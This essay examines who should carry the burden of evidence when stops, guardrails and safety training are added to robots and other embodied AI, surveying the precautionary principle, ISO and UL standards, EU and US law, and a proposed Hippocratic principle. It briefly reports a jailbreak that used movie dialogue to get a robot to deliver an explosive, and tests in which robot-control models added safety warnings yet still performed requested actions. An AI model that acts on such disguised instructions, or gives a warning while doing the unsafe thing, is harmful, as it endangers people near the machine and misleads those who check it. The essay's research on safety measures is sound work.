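# Who should carry the burden of evidence when safety measures are added to robots and other embodied AI

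## Embodied AI, safety measures and the burden of evidence

On most industrial machines, the emergency stop cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor comes to rest, and the person next to it is safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that cutting the power makes a walking two-legged robot fall over, because it needs power to keep its balance. Braking the joints also makes the robot fall, toppling like an upside-down pendulum, according to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project page from the German university RPTU.

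An emergency stop meant to protect people from a humanoid robot can make the heavy machine fall on them. But a humanoid with no stop isn't safe either, and laboratory tests can only partly show how a new kind of stop will behave on a busy factory floor. Somebody has to decide whether to fit the stop, and on what evidence. The same decision arises for hardware and software safety measures in self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones. Some people want developers to show that a safety measure does no harm before they add it. Others fear that this would leave people unprotected during testing. Both sides can appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting on threats of serious harm before the science is certain.

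### Embodied AI and its safety measures

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a congress of vehicle engineers, gives the examples of self-driving cars, robots that carry goods in warehouses, factory arms that adjust to varying tasks and drones that inspect infrastructure. It distinguishes these from older automation, which mostly repeats a fixed sequence in a space arranged for it. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the field where classical robots and AI agents overlap, which excludes ordinary industrial arms because they have little autonomy and chatbots because they have no body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues also concede that the term is partly a marketing device and that roboticists have studied safety for decades.

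A safety measure is anything people add to a robot or other embodied AI system to reduce harm. It may be hardware, software, training or an operating rule. Most measures belong to one of four kinds.

Physical limits restrict how fast or forcefully a machine can move, or how close it can get to people. Ding and colleagues describe the usual rule for distance, S = K × T + C. S is the minimum gap between the hazard and the sensor that detects a person, K is the person's approach speed (1.6 metres per second when walking), T is the time the whole system needs to stop, and C allows for how far a body can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts. For the humanoid in their test cell, the worst-case T was about 1.1 seconds, so K × T alone is nearly 1.8 metres. Limits can also cause problems. Li and colleagues mention a car that may have to briefly exceed a low speed limit in a parking area to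 avoid becoming an obstruction.

Stops and fallback manoeuvres are used when something has already gone wrong. In a fallback manoeuvre, a machine brings itself to a safer state after a fault or a crash. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that pulls over to the roadside. Engineers call the resulting state a minimum risk condition, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. For the humanoid in that paper, it is a stable standing posture with both feet on the ground.

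A guardrail is a separate check that inspects a robot's instructions, plans or actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Guardrails matter more now that some robots receive instructions through language models, which people can trick. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) mentions a case in which instructions disguised as movie dialogue got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by robot, despite the manufacturer's guardrails. Guardrails have difficulty with context. A command to pour hot water into a mug may differ very little from a command to pour it onto someone's hand, though only the first is safe. A guardrail that is too loose allows the dangerous command, while one that is too strict produces false positives, which are interventions when there was no danger, such as blocking the command to fill the mug.

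Safety training changes the AI model itself, using training data that contain information about which actions are safe. Written rules in the model's standing instructions belong in the same category because they also shape what the robot tends to do, whereas a guardrail acts on the model's output.

A safety measure backfires when it increases total harm, not whenever it hurts someone. Suppose a fleet of robots with no stop injures twenty people a year. A stop that cuts power prevents ten of those injuries but causes three new ones through falls, leaving thirteen, so it has not backfired. But if a gentler stop that keeps the robots on their feet would leave twelve, cutting power is worse by one injury a year. Compared with leaving the robots switched off, it is worse by thirteen. Whether a measure backfires therefore depends on the baseline, which is whether the robots would otherwise run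 unprotected, run with an older measure, or not run.

### The five parts of a burden

*Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) gives the usual formal definition of a burden of proof as a set of people, a statement, and a standard for judging that statement. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor) also considers the stage of the proceedings at which a party must meet the burden and the penalty for failing. A burden of evidence for a safety measure therefore has five parts, and saying only that "the burden is on the developer" specifies just one of them, who bears it.

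Candidates for carrying the burden of evidence include the company that builds the robot, the warehouse that runs it, the regulator who wants the safety measure, and the critic who thinks the measure is dangerous.

The claims that a safety measure is reliable and that it lowers total harm are easy to confuse, but evidence for one may be nearly worthless for the other. Ding and colleagues compare their humanoid with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, which has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. A dangerous failure means that the stop does not work when somebody needs it. The figure does not cover what happens after the stop works, because a standstill is harmless on ordinary machinery. On a walking humanoid, the same circuit could have the same low failure rate and still make the robot fall every time it is triggered.

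The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the burden counts as met. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases, the balance of probabilities in civil ones, and little more than a trace of evidence for some preliminary purposes. Engineering equivalents might range from a plausible argument, through simulation, to a non-inferiority test, a study designed to show that a new option is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Godden and Wells distinguish between proposing an action, which requires showing that it is possible, and recommending it, which requires showing that people ought to take it. By that reasoning, an engineer who suggests trying a guardrail on two robots has less to prove than one who wants it on the whole fleet.

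The deadline for the evidence is also a choice. A rule could require the evidence before the first robot uses the measure, before the measure spreads from ten robots to ten thousand, or within a year of its release.

Finally, a rule must specify what happens if nobody meets the burden. Black's Law Dictionary, as reproduced in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, defines the burden partly by which side loses "when there is no evidence on a question". Prakken and Sartor stress that a judge who is not convinced that a statement is true need not believe that it is false. Similarly, a developer's failure to show that a measure is safe does not show that it is harmful, but the rule must still determine whether the measure can be used. For new measures, which have little evidence behind them, this default probably settles more cases than the standard of proof does.

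Different people can also carry different parts of the burden. Prakken and Sartor explain that in a British murder trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. A rule for safety measures could work the same way. A critic would have to produce some evidence that a guardrail backfires, such as one credible incident, and only then would the developer have to persuade anyone that it does not.

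### Operating, adding and removing

An owner or a regulator may have to decide whether a machine may operate at all, whether to add a safety measure to it, or whether to remove one it already has. People often apply an argument about one of these decisions to another, but it seldom holds there because refusal has a different result in each case. Refusing to let the machine operate keeps it out of use, refusing to add a measure leaves the machine without it, and refusing to remove a measure leaves it in place.

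If companies must prove their robots safe before selling them, a robot that isn't proven safe is not sold. The public loses whatever good it would have done, but it hurts nobody. The same requirement has a different effect when applied to a guardrail for a robot that already works in a hospital. If the developer can't prove the guardrail safe, the robot keeps working without it, and whatever danger the guardrail was meant to reduce may remain. Withholding the guardrail keeps the robot out of the hospital only if the robot isn't allowed to run without it.

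The burden of evidence also matters when people want to remove a safety measure. Suppose a guardrail stops a warehouse robot several times a shift for no good reason, and the staff want the guardrail removed. If adding a measure requires no evidence but removing one requires proof, measures will accumulate over the years, including bad ones. Requiring proof for both makes the outcome depend on whether the robot happened to have the guardrail to begin with.

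Replacing a safety measure means removing one and adding another, so a careless rule about evidence can go wrong. In their humanoid cell, Ding and colleagues left out the switches that cut the power and had the robot come to a balanced standing halt instead. Engineers can certify the power cut by established methods, but they cannot yet certify the balanced halt because it depends on the robot's own balancing software. A rule based only on certification would therefore keep the power cut, even though it makes the robot fall.

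### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of environmental law. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* traces early forms of it to a Swedish act of 1969 and a West German clean air act of 1970, and notes that scholars have identified at least 19 definitions. Two of these definitions matter most here.

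Governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June of that year. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

The other dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their agreement that precautionary measures should go ahead even if some causal links remain unproven, and that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" has the duty to prove the case. SEHN takes this to mean that those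 responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness. The participants' statement also calls for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action".

Campaigners have often treated the Wingspread burden and the Rio sentence as one idea. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) puts them side by side, leaving out the word "cost-effective". Combining them does little damage in the case of a chemical plant, because the plant is plainly the activity and a filter on its chimney is plainly the precaution. With embodied AI, it is less clear which part is the activity and which is the precaution.

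In one hypothetical case, a delivery robot already works on crowded pavements and could seriously injure someone. An engineer proposes a guardrail that freezes the robot whenever its planned path looks dangerous. Simulations suggest the guardrail would reduce collisions, but nobody knows how often the robot would freeze in the middle of a road.

A city official who extends the Rio wording from the environment to injuries will treat the robot as the threat and the guardrail as the protection. The official will conclude that, if the guardrail is cost-effective, it should be added without waiting for complete evidence.

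A fellow official with the same facts and doubts can reach the opposite decision by starting from the Wingspread burden. On this reasoning, installing the guardrail might get someone hurt, so it is an activity that raises a threat of harm, and the engineer is its proponent. The guardrail therefore stays off until the engineer shows that it is harmless.

The second official may have misread the text. The Wingspread participants had toxic substances and the exploitation of resources in mind, and they wrote of "precautionary measures" as the answer to an activity, which suggests that a guardrail belongs with the measures. This reading is fair and perhaps more natural. But Howard's commentary in *Eight Tenets of Precaution* rewords the burden as falling on the proponent of a "technological activity". A software update to a thousand robots easily fits that phrase, even if it is called a safety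 measure, because the label does not settle what the update will do.

The Rio reading also has a weakness. A measure that backfires gives no protection, so it cannot be cost-effective at any price. An official who approves the guardrail on this reading assumes that it works, which is the point in doubt. Principle 15 fits best where people are unsure how serious a threat is but fairly sure that the remedy would help at least somewhat. Here, it is unclear whether the guardrail would reduce harm or increase it.

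| Decision | Under the Rio wording | Under the Wingspread burden |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot operate | Doubt about the danger is no reason to put off restrictions | The developer must show that the robot is harmless |
| Add the guardrail | Doubt is no reason to put it off, if it is cost-effective | If adding it is an activity, the engineer must show that it is harmless |
| Remove the guardrail | Doubt is no reason to give up protection | Whoever wants it gone must show that removal is harmless |

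Both wordings support caution about operating the robot and about removing the guardrail. They differ only on adding it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the principle incoherent because precautions can also do harm, according to a summary on the University of Texas blog Ethics Unwrapped.

### The two possible errors

Decision-makers can err by deploying a safety measure that does harm or by withholding one that would have done good. Failure-First, a research programme on the safety of embodied AI, acknowledges in its own proposal for pre-deployment checks that they would block helpful measures if too strict and miss harmful ones if too lenient. Harm from a deployed measure is easier to see, because investigators can often trace an injury to a stop that made a robot fall, but nobody can identify a pedestrian whom a missing guardrail would have saved.

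Suppose a safety measure averts harm B if it works and causes extra harm H if it backfires, which happens with probability p. Deploying it lowers expected harm when pH < (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p < B/(B + H). This means p must be below one half if B and H are equal, and below one in ten if H is nine times B. Delay also matters, because each month of testing forfeits a month of B, while a measure that backfires keeps doing harm until somebody notices and withdraws it. The decision to deploy or keep testing therefore depends heavily on how often measures backfire, whether anyone can find that out in advance, and how much harm the measure could avert during the wait.

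One view is that developers must check beforehand whether a safety measure could make matters worse, and hold it back if it fails the check. Failure-First calls this a Hippocratic principle, after the medical rule of doing no harm. The opposing view is that safety measures should go ahead unless somebody shows that they are harmful. This view draws on AI regulation, where *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence can delay protection. A third view is that the evidence required should depend on the measure, with little needed for one that an operator can switch off within minutes and much more for one that could injure people before anyone notices.

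## What existing standards and laws require of a safety measure

All three views are proposals, but robot and car makers already work under standards and laws that deal with safety measures. Most of these put the burden on the manufacturer to look for dangers that a measure might create, but they seldom require anyone to show that there are none.

### Machinery

The general standard for machinery safety is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The edition in force is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) is a draft of its replacement. A notice from the German standards body DIN, *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists a further draft from July 2026.

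Under ISO 12100, a designer sets out how people will use and misuse the machine, lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether it needs reducing. The designer then reduces risks in a fixed order, first by designing out the hazard, then with guards and protective devices such as automatic stops, and last with warnings and instructions. After each step the designer "shall also check whether additional hazards are introduced or other risks increased". Any new hazard goes on the list and needs its own measure. The 2010 edition has the same duty in nearly the same words. That edition merged older standards without technical change, so the duty is probably older.

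The draft is more specific about emergency stops, which must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards. Where that is impossible, designers should question whether a stop is the best solution. This applies directly to the falling humanoid, because Ding and colleagues could not certify that it would keep its balance while halting.

The standard of proof is low. ISO advises designers to focus on reducing risk rather than on "absolute precision in risk estimation", and accepts that many of them can only estimate risk in words such as "low" or "serious". According to guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the value of risk assessment lies in the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the results. The draft is stricter about accident records. A designer may not infer low risk from a lack of accidents, so it is not enough that a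 stop has never hurt anyone.

The burden of evidence usually falls on the manufacturer's designer, but it can also fall on the supplier, the integrator who installs the machine, or a user who changes the machine in a way that affects safety. ISO 12100 doesn't require an outsider to check their work.

### A stop that blocks a hospital corridor

A hypothetical wheeled robot carries linen and meals around a hospital and bumps into about four people a year. Its manufacturer wants to add an automatic stop that locks the wheels whenever a sensor detects someone within a metre or no longer gets a clear reading. A nurse then has to reset it.

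The designer starts with the collisions. The people at risk include visitors and children who know little about the robot, and the worst realistic injury is perhaps a broken hip. The robot has to share the corridor, so the designer can't remove the hazard altogether and chooses the stop.

The next step is to check whether the safety measure creates new hazards. The corridor is 2.4 metres wide and the robot is 0.8 metres wide. If the robot stops in the middle to avoid bumping into someone, it leaves 0.8 metres on each side, and a hospital bed about a metre wide can't get past. A patient on the way to emergency surgery could die because of the delay.

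The blocked corridor goes on the list. It is an unlikely cause of death, but ISO requires designers to consider the most severe harm that could realistically occur, even at low probability. The designer then works through the same order again:

- The robot could drive to the wall before stopping, which leaves 1.6 metres for the bed.
- A lever could free the wheels so that staff can push the robot away. The draft suggests similar arrangements for rescuing trapped people after an emergency stop.
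- The manual could tell porters where the lever is.

Each of these needs its own check. A robot that heads for the wall keeps moving for a few seconds after detecting a person, and one with freed wheels can roll down a ramp. The draft also requires an estimate of people's incentive to bypass a measure that slows their work, so the designer has to consider whether nurses tired of resetting the robot will tape over the sensor.

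None of this shows whether the stop reduces total harm. Suppose it triggers 50 times a year and blocks the corridor for six minutes each time. If 200 urgent bed transfers use that corridor each year at random times, about one every nine years will meet a stopped robot. Many hospitals might accept that to prevent up to four collisions a year. But the estimate assumes that the timing of transfers is unrelated to the stops, which may not hold in a fire. Smoke can blind the sensors, so every robot in the building might stop just as staff are moving the beds out.

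ISO 12100 doesn't require the designer to do this calculation or to test the stop in an evacuation drill. The draft calls for quantitative comparison of alternative measures only "whenever appropriate". A reasoned note that the remaining risk is low would probably be enough.

### Medical devices

A robot that only carries linen is not a medical device, but a surgical robot is, and its manufacturer would normally follow a different standard, ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019). This standard requires manufacturers to verify that a safety measure is present in the finished device, verify that it reduces the risk, and review whether it has introduced new hazards or changed the risks already identified. Verifying that the measure reduces the risk can involve tests with users or even clinical studies, while the review can often be done on paper. ISO 14971 therefore requires stronger evidence that a measure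 works than that it does no harm elsewhere.

A measure can pass all three and still increase the total number of injuries. Suppose a manufacturer accepts up to five injuries per million hours from any one hazard and up to ten overall. Its surgical robot injures six people per million hours by striking staff with its arm. A new stop function cuts that to three but causes four injuries by freezing the arm mid-operation. Total injuries rise from six to seven per million hours, but the manufacturer can accept the result because each hazard is below five and the total is below ten.

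The standard's benefit-risk analysis might not reveal this either. It weighs the benefits of the whole device against the remaining risk, and the benefits of a useful surgical robot could easily outweigh seven injuries. Comparing the robot with the same robot before the stop was added would reveal the problem, but ISO 14971 doesn't require that comparison. The manufacturer also chose the limits of five and ten. ISO sets no universal level of acceptable risk because devices, laws and local values differ too much.

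Manufacturers have some room to refuse a harmful measure. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, guidance from the British standards body BSI, explains that once a risk is as low as possible, a further control may be unnecessary, particularly if it could worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

After the sale, the manufacturer must collect reports from users, look for hazards it had missed and reassess the measures already in place. ISO's rationale is that modelling can't substitute for a real device in the hands of real users. Anyone checking compliance inspects the manufacturer's file, so the quality of the check depends heavily on what the manufacturer wrote down.

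Medicines are regulated more strictly, because the developer has to persuade an outside regulator. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes how American drug developers must test a new drug extensively, in the laboratory and on people, before the regulator approves it.

### Self-driving cars

Two further standards deal with machines that can hurt people even when no part has failed. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers driving functions that work as designed but misjudge a situation. A car's emergency braking might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, and the car behind might run into it. The standard explicitly includes emergency intervention systems, so the safety measure itself is investigated.

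Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with the known hazardous situations through analysis and targeted tests. For the unknown ones, they drive long distances or run many simulations to show that few remain. If they change the function to remove one danger, they repeat the analysis on the changed version. This is much more testing than ISO 12100 requires.

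The company also sets its own criterion for acceptable risk. It may choose a "positive risk balance", which requires the car to cause less harm than comparable human driving. This criterion tests net benefit, but it is optional, and companies usually apply it to a whole driving system rather than to one measure within it.

The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020. The standard requires a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer chooses the mix of analysis, simulation and road testing, and UL 4600 sets no minimum test distance or maximum crash rate. An assessor independent of the design team then examines the argument, but may work for the same company.

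If a self-driving car is designed to pull over after a fault, its safety case should cover that manoeuvre, including the danger to passengers left at the side of a motorway. The developer has to argue that the car is safe with the manoeuvre, which is different from arguing that the manoeuvre makes the car safer.

### European law

Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. In the European Union, the main law for robots will soon be the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks.

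The Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for the risk assessment. Like the Directive, it requires an emergency stop to work without creating additional risks, and it lets the manufacturer leave out the stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk.

Manufacturers of most machines check their own compliance and sign a declaration. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, although it is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that no longer learns after the sale. A hospital that modifies its own robot can become subject to the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard serious enough to require further protective devices.

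Following an officially recognised standard normally gives the manufacturer a presumption of conformity, so anyone who doubts the machine has to show what is wrong with it. Certifico, an Italian site on technical regulation, points out that the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 does not have this status under the new Regulation and does not cover all of its requirements. Until the delayed revision is published, manufacturers may have to argue compliance point by point, which would be a heavier burden.

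For high-risk AI systems, Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them, and test the system before selling it. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall. The measures must also take account of the "effects and possible interaction resulting from the combined application of the requirements", meaning the Act's own requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. This provision does not quite require the provider to check whether a robot's stop interferes with its guardrail, though such a check would be one sensible way to comply.

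Failure-First argues that the Act has a gap. It proposes that Article 9's duty to identify foreseeable risks should include risks from safety measures, and warns that the authorities may otherwise certify systems whose safety mechanisms make outcomes worse. The claim is partly right. On an ordinary reading, the Act already covers these risks, because a guardrail built into a robot's AI is part of the system, and any danger it creates counts towards the residual risk that has to be acceptable. But the Act has no explicit instruction to review the side effects of each measure, and it doesn't require a comparison with the system as it was before the measure.

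Failure-First also recommends that ISO and other standards bodies include this kind of harm in their safety evaluation standards for AI. ISO standards for machinery and medical devices already included such a duty. Even the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 had a clause on risks arising from risk control measures.

The larger problem is that Article 9 will not apply directly to most embodied AI. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The same law took machinery off the list of products that must meet the full set of high-risk rules, a list that never included cars or drones. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation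 by 2 August 2028, as EUROGIP explains. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these must reflect the Act's main duties, including risk management. Article 9 will therefore apply directly to many surgical robots, but it will affect delivery robots and self-driving cars only through other laws, and nobody yet knows how closely those laws will follow its wording.

The amendment also clarified when an AI system counts as a safety component, which is one of the main ways a system is classed as high-risk. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) includes systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and excludes those intended only for convenience or efficiency. An AI guardrail can therefore face heavier duties than an AI route planner in the same robot. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act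 amendments enter into force* reports that the presence of high-risk AI alone does not require a third-party assessment where product law already lets manufacturers assess themselves against recognised standards.

### American road law

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and no official approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards and order a recall if one fails a standard or has a safety defect.

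A manufacturer may therefore add a safety measure that no standard requires, without first showing the government that it helps. If the measure starts causing crashes, the manufacturer must recall the cars once it recognises a safety defect. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, NHTSA has to show that it exists.

Removing a measure is harder, because federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair shops from knowingly disabling any equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard. Once the rule on automatic emergency braking takes effect, for example, a dealer could not disable the system for a customer tired of false alarms. The law also bars a repair shop from adding a device that it knows will disable a required one. It doesn't bind private owners or protect equipment that no federal standard requires.

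In the 1990s airbags saved many lives but killed some small children and some drivers who sat very close to the wheel. A repair shop that switched off the airbag for such a driver would have broken the law, even though the driver was probably safer without it. In 1997 NHTSA created an exemption that let owners apply for an on-off switch by declaring that they or their passengers belonged to a listed risk group. They didn't have to prove that the airbag would hurt them. Anyone who wants to remove required equipment for a reason that no exemption covers must first persuade the agency to change the rules.

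### From looking for harm to ruling it out

| Standard or law | Evidence required about harm from a measure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Analysis of new hazards and increased risks | The designer |
| ISO 14971 | Review of side effects, plus verification that the measure works | The manufacturer, then anyone who inspects its file |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis and extensive testing; net benefit is an optional criterion | The company |
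| UL 4600 | An argument that the whole product is acceptably safe | An independent assessor, possibly from the same company |
| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment; an emergency stop must create no additional risks | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some machine learning |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Risk analysis and testing of the whole system | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product |
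| US road law | None in advance for measures that no standard requires | NHTSA, after the sale |

Almost all of these rules suit a machine still in design. If a designer can't deal with a hazard that a stop creates, the robot shouldn't go on sale. The rules are less suited to a robot already in service, because it may keep running without the stop. The standards do cover modifications, but their procedure doesn't require the designer to count the harm that occurs during the analysis.

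The October 2025 draft of ISO 12100 has a new clause for machines already in service, which is the closest provision in this section to a duty to prove the absence of harm. Under it, nobody may change a safety-related setting by remote update without confirming that the update does not "create any hazardous situation". Taken literally, this would prohibit many useful measures. The hospital robot's stop creates a hazardous situation whenever it blocks the corridor, even if it prevents four collisions a year. The rest of the draft allows for some residual risk in every machine, so the clause probably means that an update must not create an intolerable risk. The clause doesn't specify who has to confirm this, or on what evidence.

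## The view that developers must first show a measure does no harm

On 18 March 2026 Failure-First proposed a duty that is broader than ISO's draft clause on remote updates, because it would apply to every safety measure on every embodied AI system. It is also less strict, because a measure with a known side effect could still pass.

### The Hippocratic principle

Under the principle, anyone who wants to deploy a safety measure must first evaluate whether it could make outcomes worse and verify that its expected benefits exceed the harm it is likely to cause. Both duties apply to the conditions in which the robot will work, including the languages people speak to it, the places it goes and how long it runs. Existing standards already require designers to look for new hazards, so the principle mainly adds the comparison of benefit with harm and a default against deploying the measure.

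The view does not forbid all harm, though its name suggests it does. In *Primum Non Nocere*, the American physician Rohlfsen explains that "first, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath and that, taken literally, it would forbid amputating a limb to save a life. Rohlfsen suggests "first, look for error" as an improvement, which is closer to what Failure-First proposes for developers.

The proposal has four checks. Suppose a developer applies them to the guardrail that freezes a delivery robot whenever its planned path looks dangerous.

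- In the check for new failures, the developer looks for harm that could not happen without the guardrail. The robot might freeze in the middle of a road, or the guardrail might report a danger as handled while the robot keeps moving.
- In the check on priorities, the developer estimates what share of all the robot's harm the guardrail addresses, and considers whether having it will lead the company to neglect something worse, such as worn brakes.
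- The check on institutions is about what other people will conclude. A certificate for the guardrail might persuade the city that the robot needs no further monitoring.
- In the check across settings, the developer finds out whether the guardrail still helps in snow, after twelve hours of work, or in another language. Language is on the list because Fukui, in *Alignment Backfire* (2026), found that safety instructions for simulated groups of chatbots helped in English and did harm in Japanese.

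The decision rule is less strict than the checks. If the developer finds a way the measure directly causes harm, the benefit must exceed that harm "with a stated margin". The developer must also disclose what share of total harm the measure addresses and what risks remain. The measure must help in every setting tested, or the developer must exclude the settings where it does harm. If a measure fails, the developer cannot deploy it until they fix the problem or limit the measure to settings where it passes.

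A guardrail that causes three injuries a year could therefore pass if it prevents ten. Failure-First doesn't specify how large the margin should be or who sets it. The rule also gives developers a reason not to search carefully for side effects, because they have to show that the benefits outweigh a side effect only if they find it. And although the principle covers the full range of working conditions, the rule applies only to those that somebody has tested.

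In a companion report, Failure-First is stricter about evidence. It says whoever deploys a measure must show that outcomes don't get worse at the point where people are physically at risk. Better scores on a test of the robot's language would not be enough. In a later report, Failure-First also wants each measure to come with a data sheet, like the leaflet in a box of medicine, explaining how the measure works, where it has helped, when not to use it, how it interacts with other measures and what side effects to watch for.

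### Why check first

Safety measures spread easily because people trust them. A city that would hesitate over a new navigation system may welcome a new safety measure, and a software update can install that measure, along with any fault in it, on every robot overnight.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a similar problem in medicine. *Combating Disease Mongering* recounts his argument that prevention across a whole population could achieve more than treating only the people at highest risk. But Rose called the balance of benefit and risk "worrisome", because everyone bears the side effects while each person has only a small chance of benefiting.

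Suppose 20 robots in a fleet of 10,000 would each injure someone this year. A guardrail installed on all 10,000 would prevent those 20 injuries but cause one robot in 400 to injure someone. It would therefore cause 25 injuries, five more than it prevents, even though 399 robots in 400 would never show a problem.

Doctors have made this kind of mistake with trusted preventive treatments. Before 2002, they widely prescribed hormone therapy after menopause, partly to protect women's hearts. *Overview of Aging, Skin Health, Estrogen, Menopause and HRT* reports that a large trial then found higher risks of breast cancer, stroke, blood clots and coronary heart disease among women taking combined pills, who had started on average ten years after menopause. The early results did not separate women by age. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists the therapy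 among 396 medical reversals, cases where a trial contradicted established practice, but also cites later evidence that it does not change the overall risk of death. The 396 cases show that trusted practices can be wrong, but many involve treatments that turned out to be useless rather than harmful, so the total does not measure how often preventive treatments cause harm.

A measure can also do harm by seeming more effective than it is. A warehouse manager who knows that a robot has a guardrail may take down a fence or send a supervisor elsewhere. Failure-First describes a possible source of such misplaced trust. It tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In half of 58 recorded runs, the model added a safety warning but still produced the requested action. None of the models refused outright. Someone who graded only the text could easily have mistaken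 the warnings for caution.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) found a similar gap in four chatbots tested on therapy conversations. In cases of imminent risk, three of the four scored between 0.89 and 1.00 for acknowledging the patient, which mostly reflects warmth. Three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutically appropriate answers.

Certificates can create false confidence in the same way. If a robot maker buys a certified AI model and retrains it for its own robot, the model might lose its safety properties while customers still trust the certificate. Failure-First's *When Defenses Backfire* compared 100 pairs of original and modified models and found a statistically significant loss of safety in 25. But none of the robot tests, therapy tests or model comparisons showed false confidence leading people to remove other protection, such as a fence, so that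 effect is plausible but not established.

On this view, the burden should fall on the developer because the developer has the data. The developer can find out how often a guardrail intervenes, what the robot was doing at the time and which test runs went badly. Critics usually can't get these records, but they would need them if they had to prove harm before a measure was held back. Failure-First argues that voluntary disclosure won't solve this, because a company that sells safety products has commercial reasons to keep quiet about their failures. It cites drug trials, where favourable results have been published more often than unfavourable ones.

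A moral argument for this view also draws on the physician David Sackett, whom Tesser (2026) quotes in *O princípio da precaução nas ações preventivas*. Sackett promised patients who came to him for help only that he would do his best. But he thought a doctor who urges prevention on healthy people is promising that it will, on average, leave them better off, and that this promise needs evidence from randomised trials. The same reasoning could apply to a delivery robot's guardrail, since the pedestrians it passes didn't ask for one.

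Tesser also suggests that health authorities rarely apply the precautionary principle to their own preventive programmes because precaution and prevention have the same aim and often the same people are responsible for both. Engineers who add a guardrail to protect the public may find it just as hard to see that the guardrail could itself be dangerous.

### Adding a protection or taking a hazard away

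Geoffrey Rose thought some preventive measures needed stronger evidence than others. *Geoffrey Rose and the precautionary principle* (Tesser and Norman, 2019) builds on a single page of his work that divides these measures into two groups. Some remove an unnatural exposure, for example by getting people to stop smoking or taking chemicals out of food. Rose considered these generally safe, so a reasonable presumption of benefit was enough. Others add something unnatural, such as a drug or vaccine, in the hope of protecting people. For those, Rose wrote, "there can be no prior presupposition of safety", and stronger evidence was necessary.

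Tesser and Norman put the burden of evidence on the professionals and health systems that propose added measures. They want randomised trials beforehand, observational studies afterwards, and raw data that other scientists can check. The trials must measure outcomes such as illness and death, since a drug can improve someone's cholesterol without helping them live longer. *A conceptual framework for good preventive practices (or for quaternary prevention)* does not require high-grade trials for measures that only remove a hazard.

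Rose based the distinction on the conditions that evolution adapted humans to, and robots have no equivalent. But the distinction still makes sense for a hazard such as speed. Suppose a city caps delivery robots at 5 kilometres an hour instead of 8. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot at the new limit has about 39% of the energy it had at the old one. The cap gives the robot no new abilities, because it could always travel that slowly. A short analysis might be enough to justify the cap.

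An automatic override needs more evidence. Suppose new software takes control from the robot's remote operator and brakes or swerves when it predicts a collision. The robot can then move suddenly without a person's command, and will sometimes do so by mistake. By Rose's reasoning, the developer should have good evidence before adding the software. The developer should measure injuries, because detecting a high proportion of pedestrians correctly is only an intermediate result, like lowering cholesterol.

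Engineers already tend toward this view, since ISO 12100 puts designing out a hazard ahead of adding protective devices. Failure-First concedes that limits on force and speed may have no measurable side effects.

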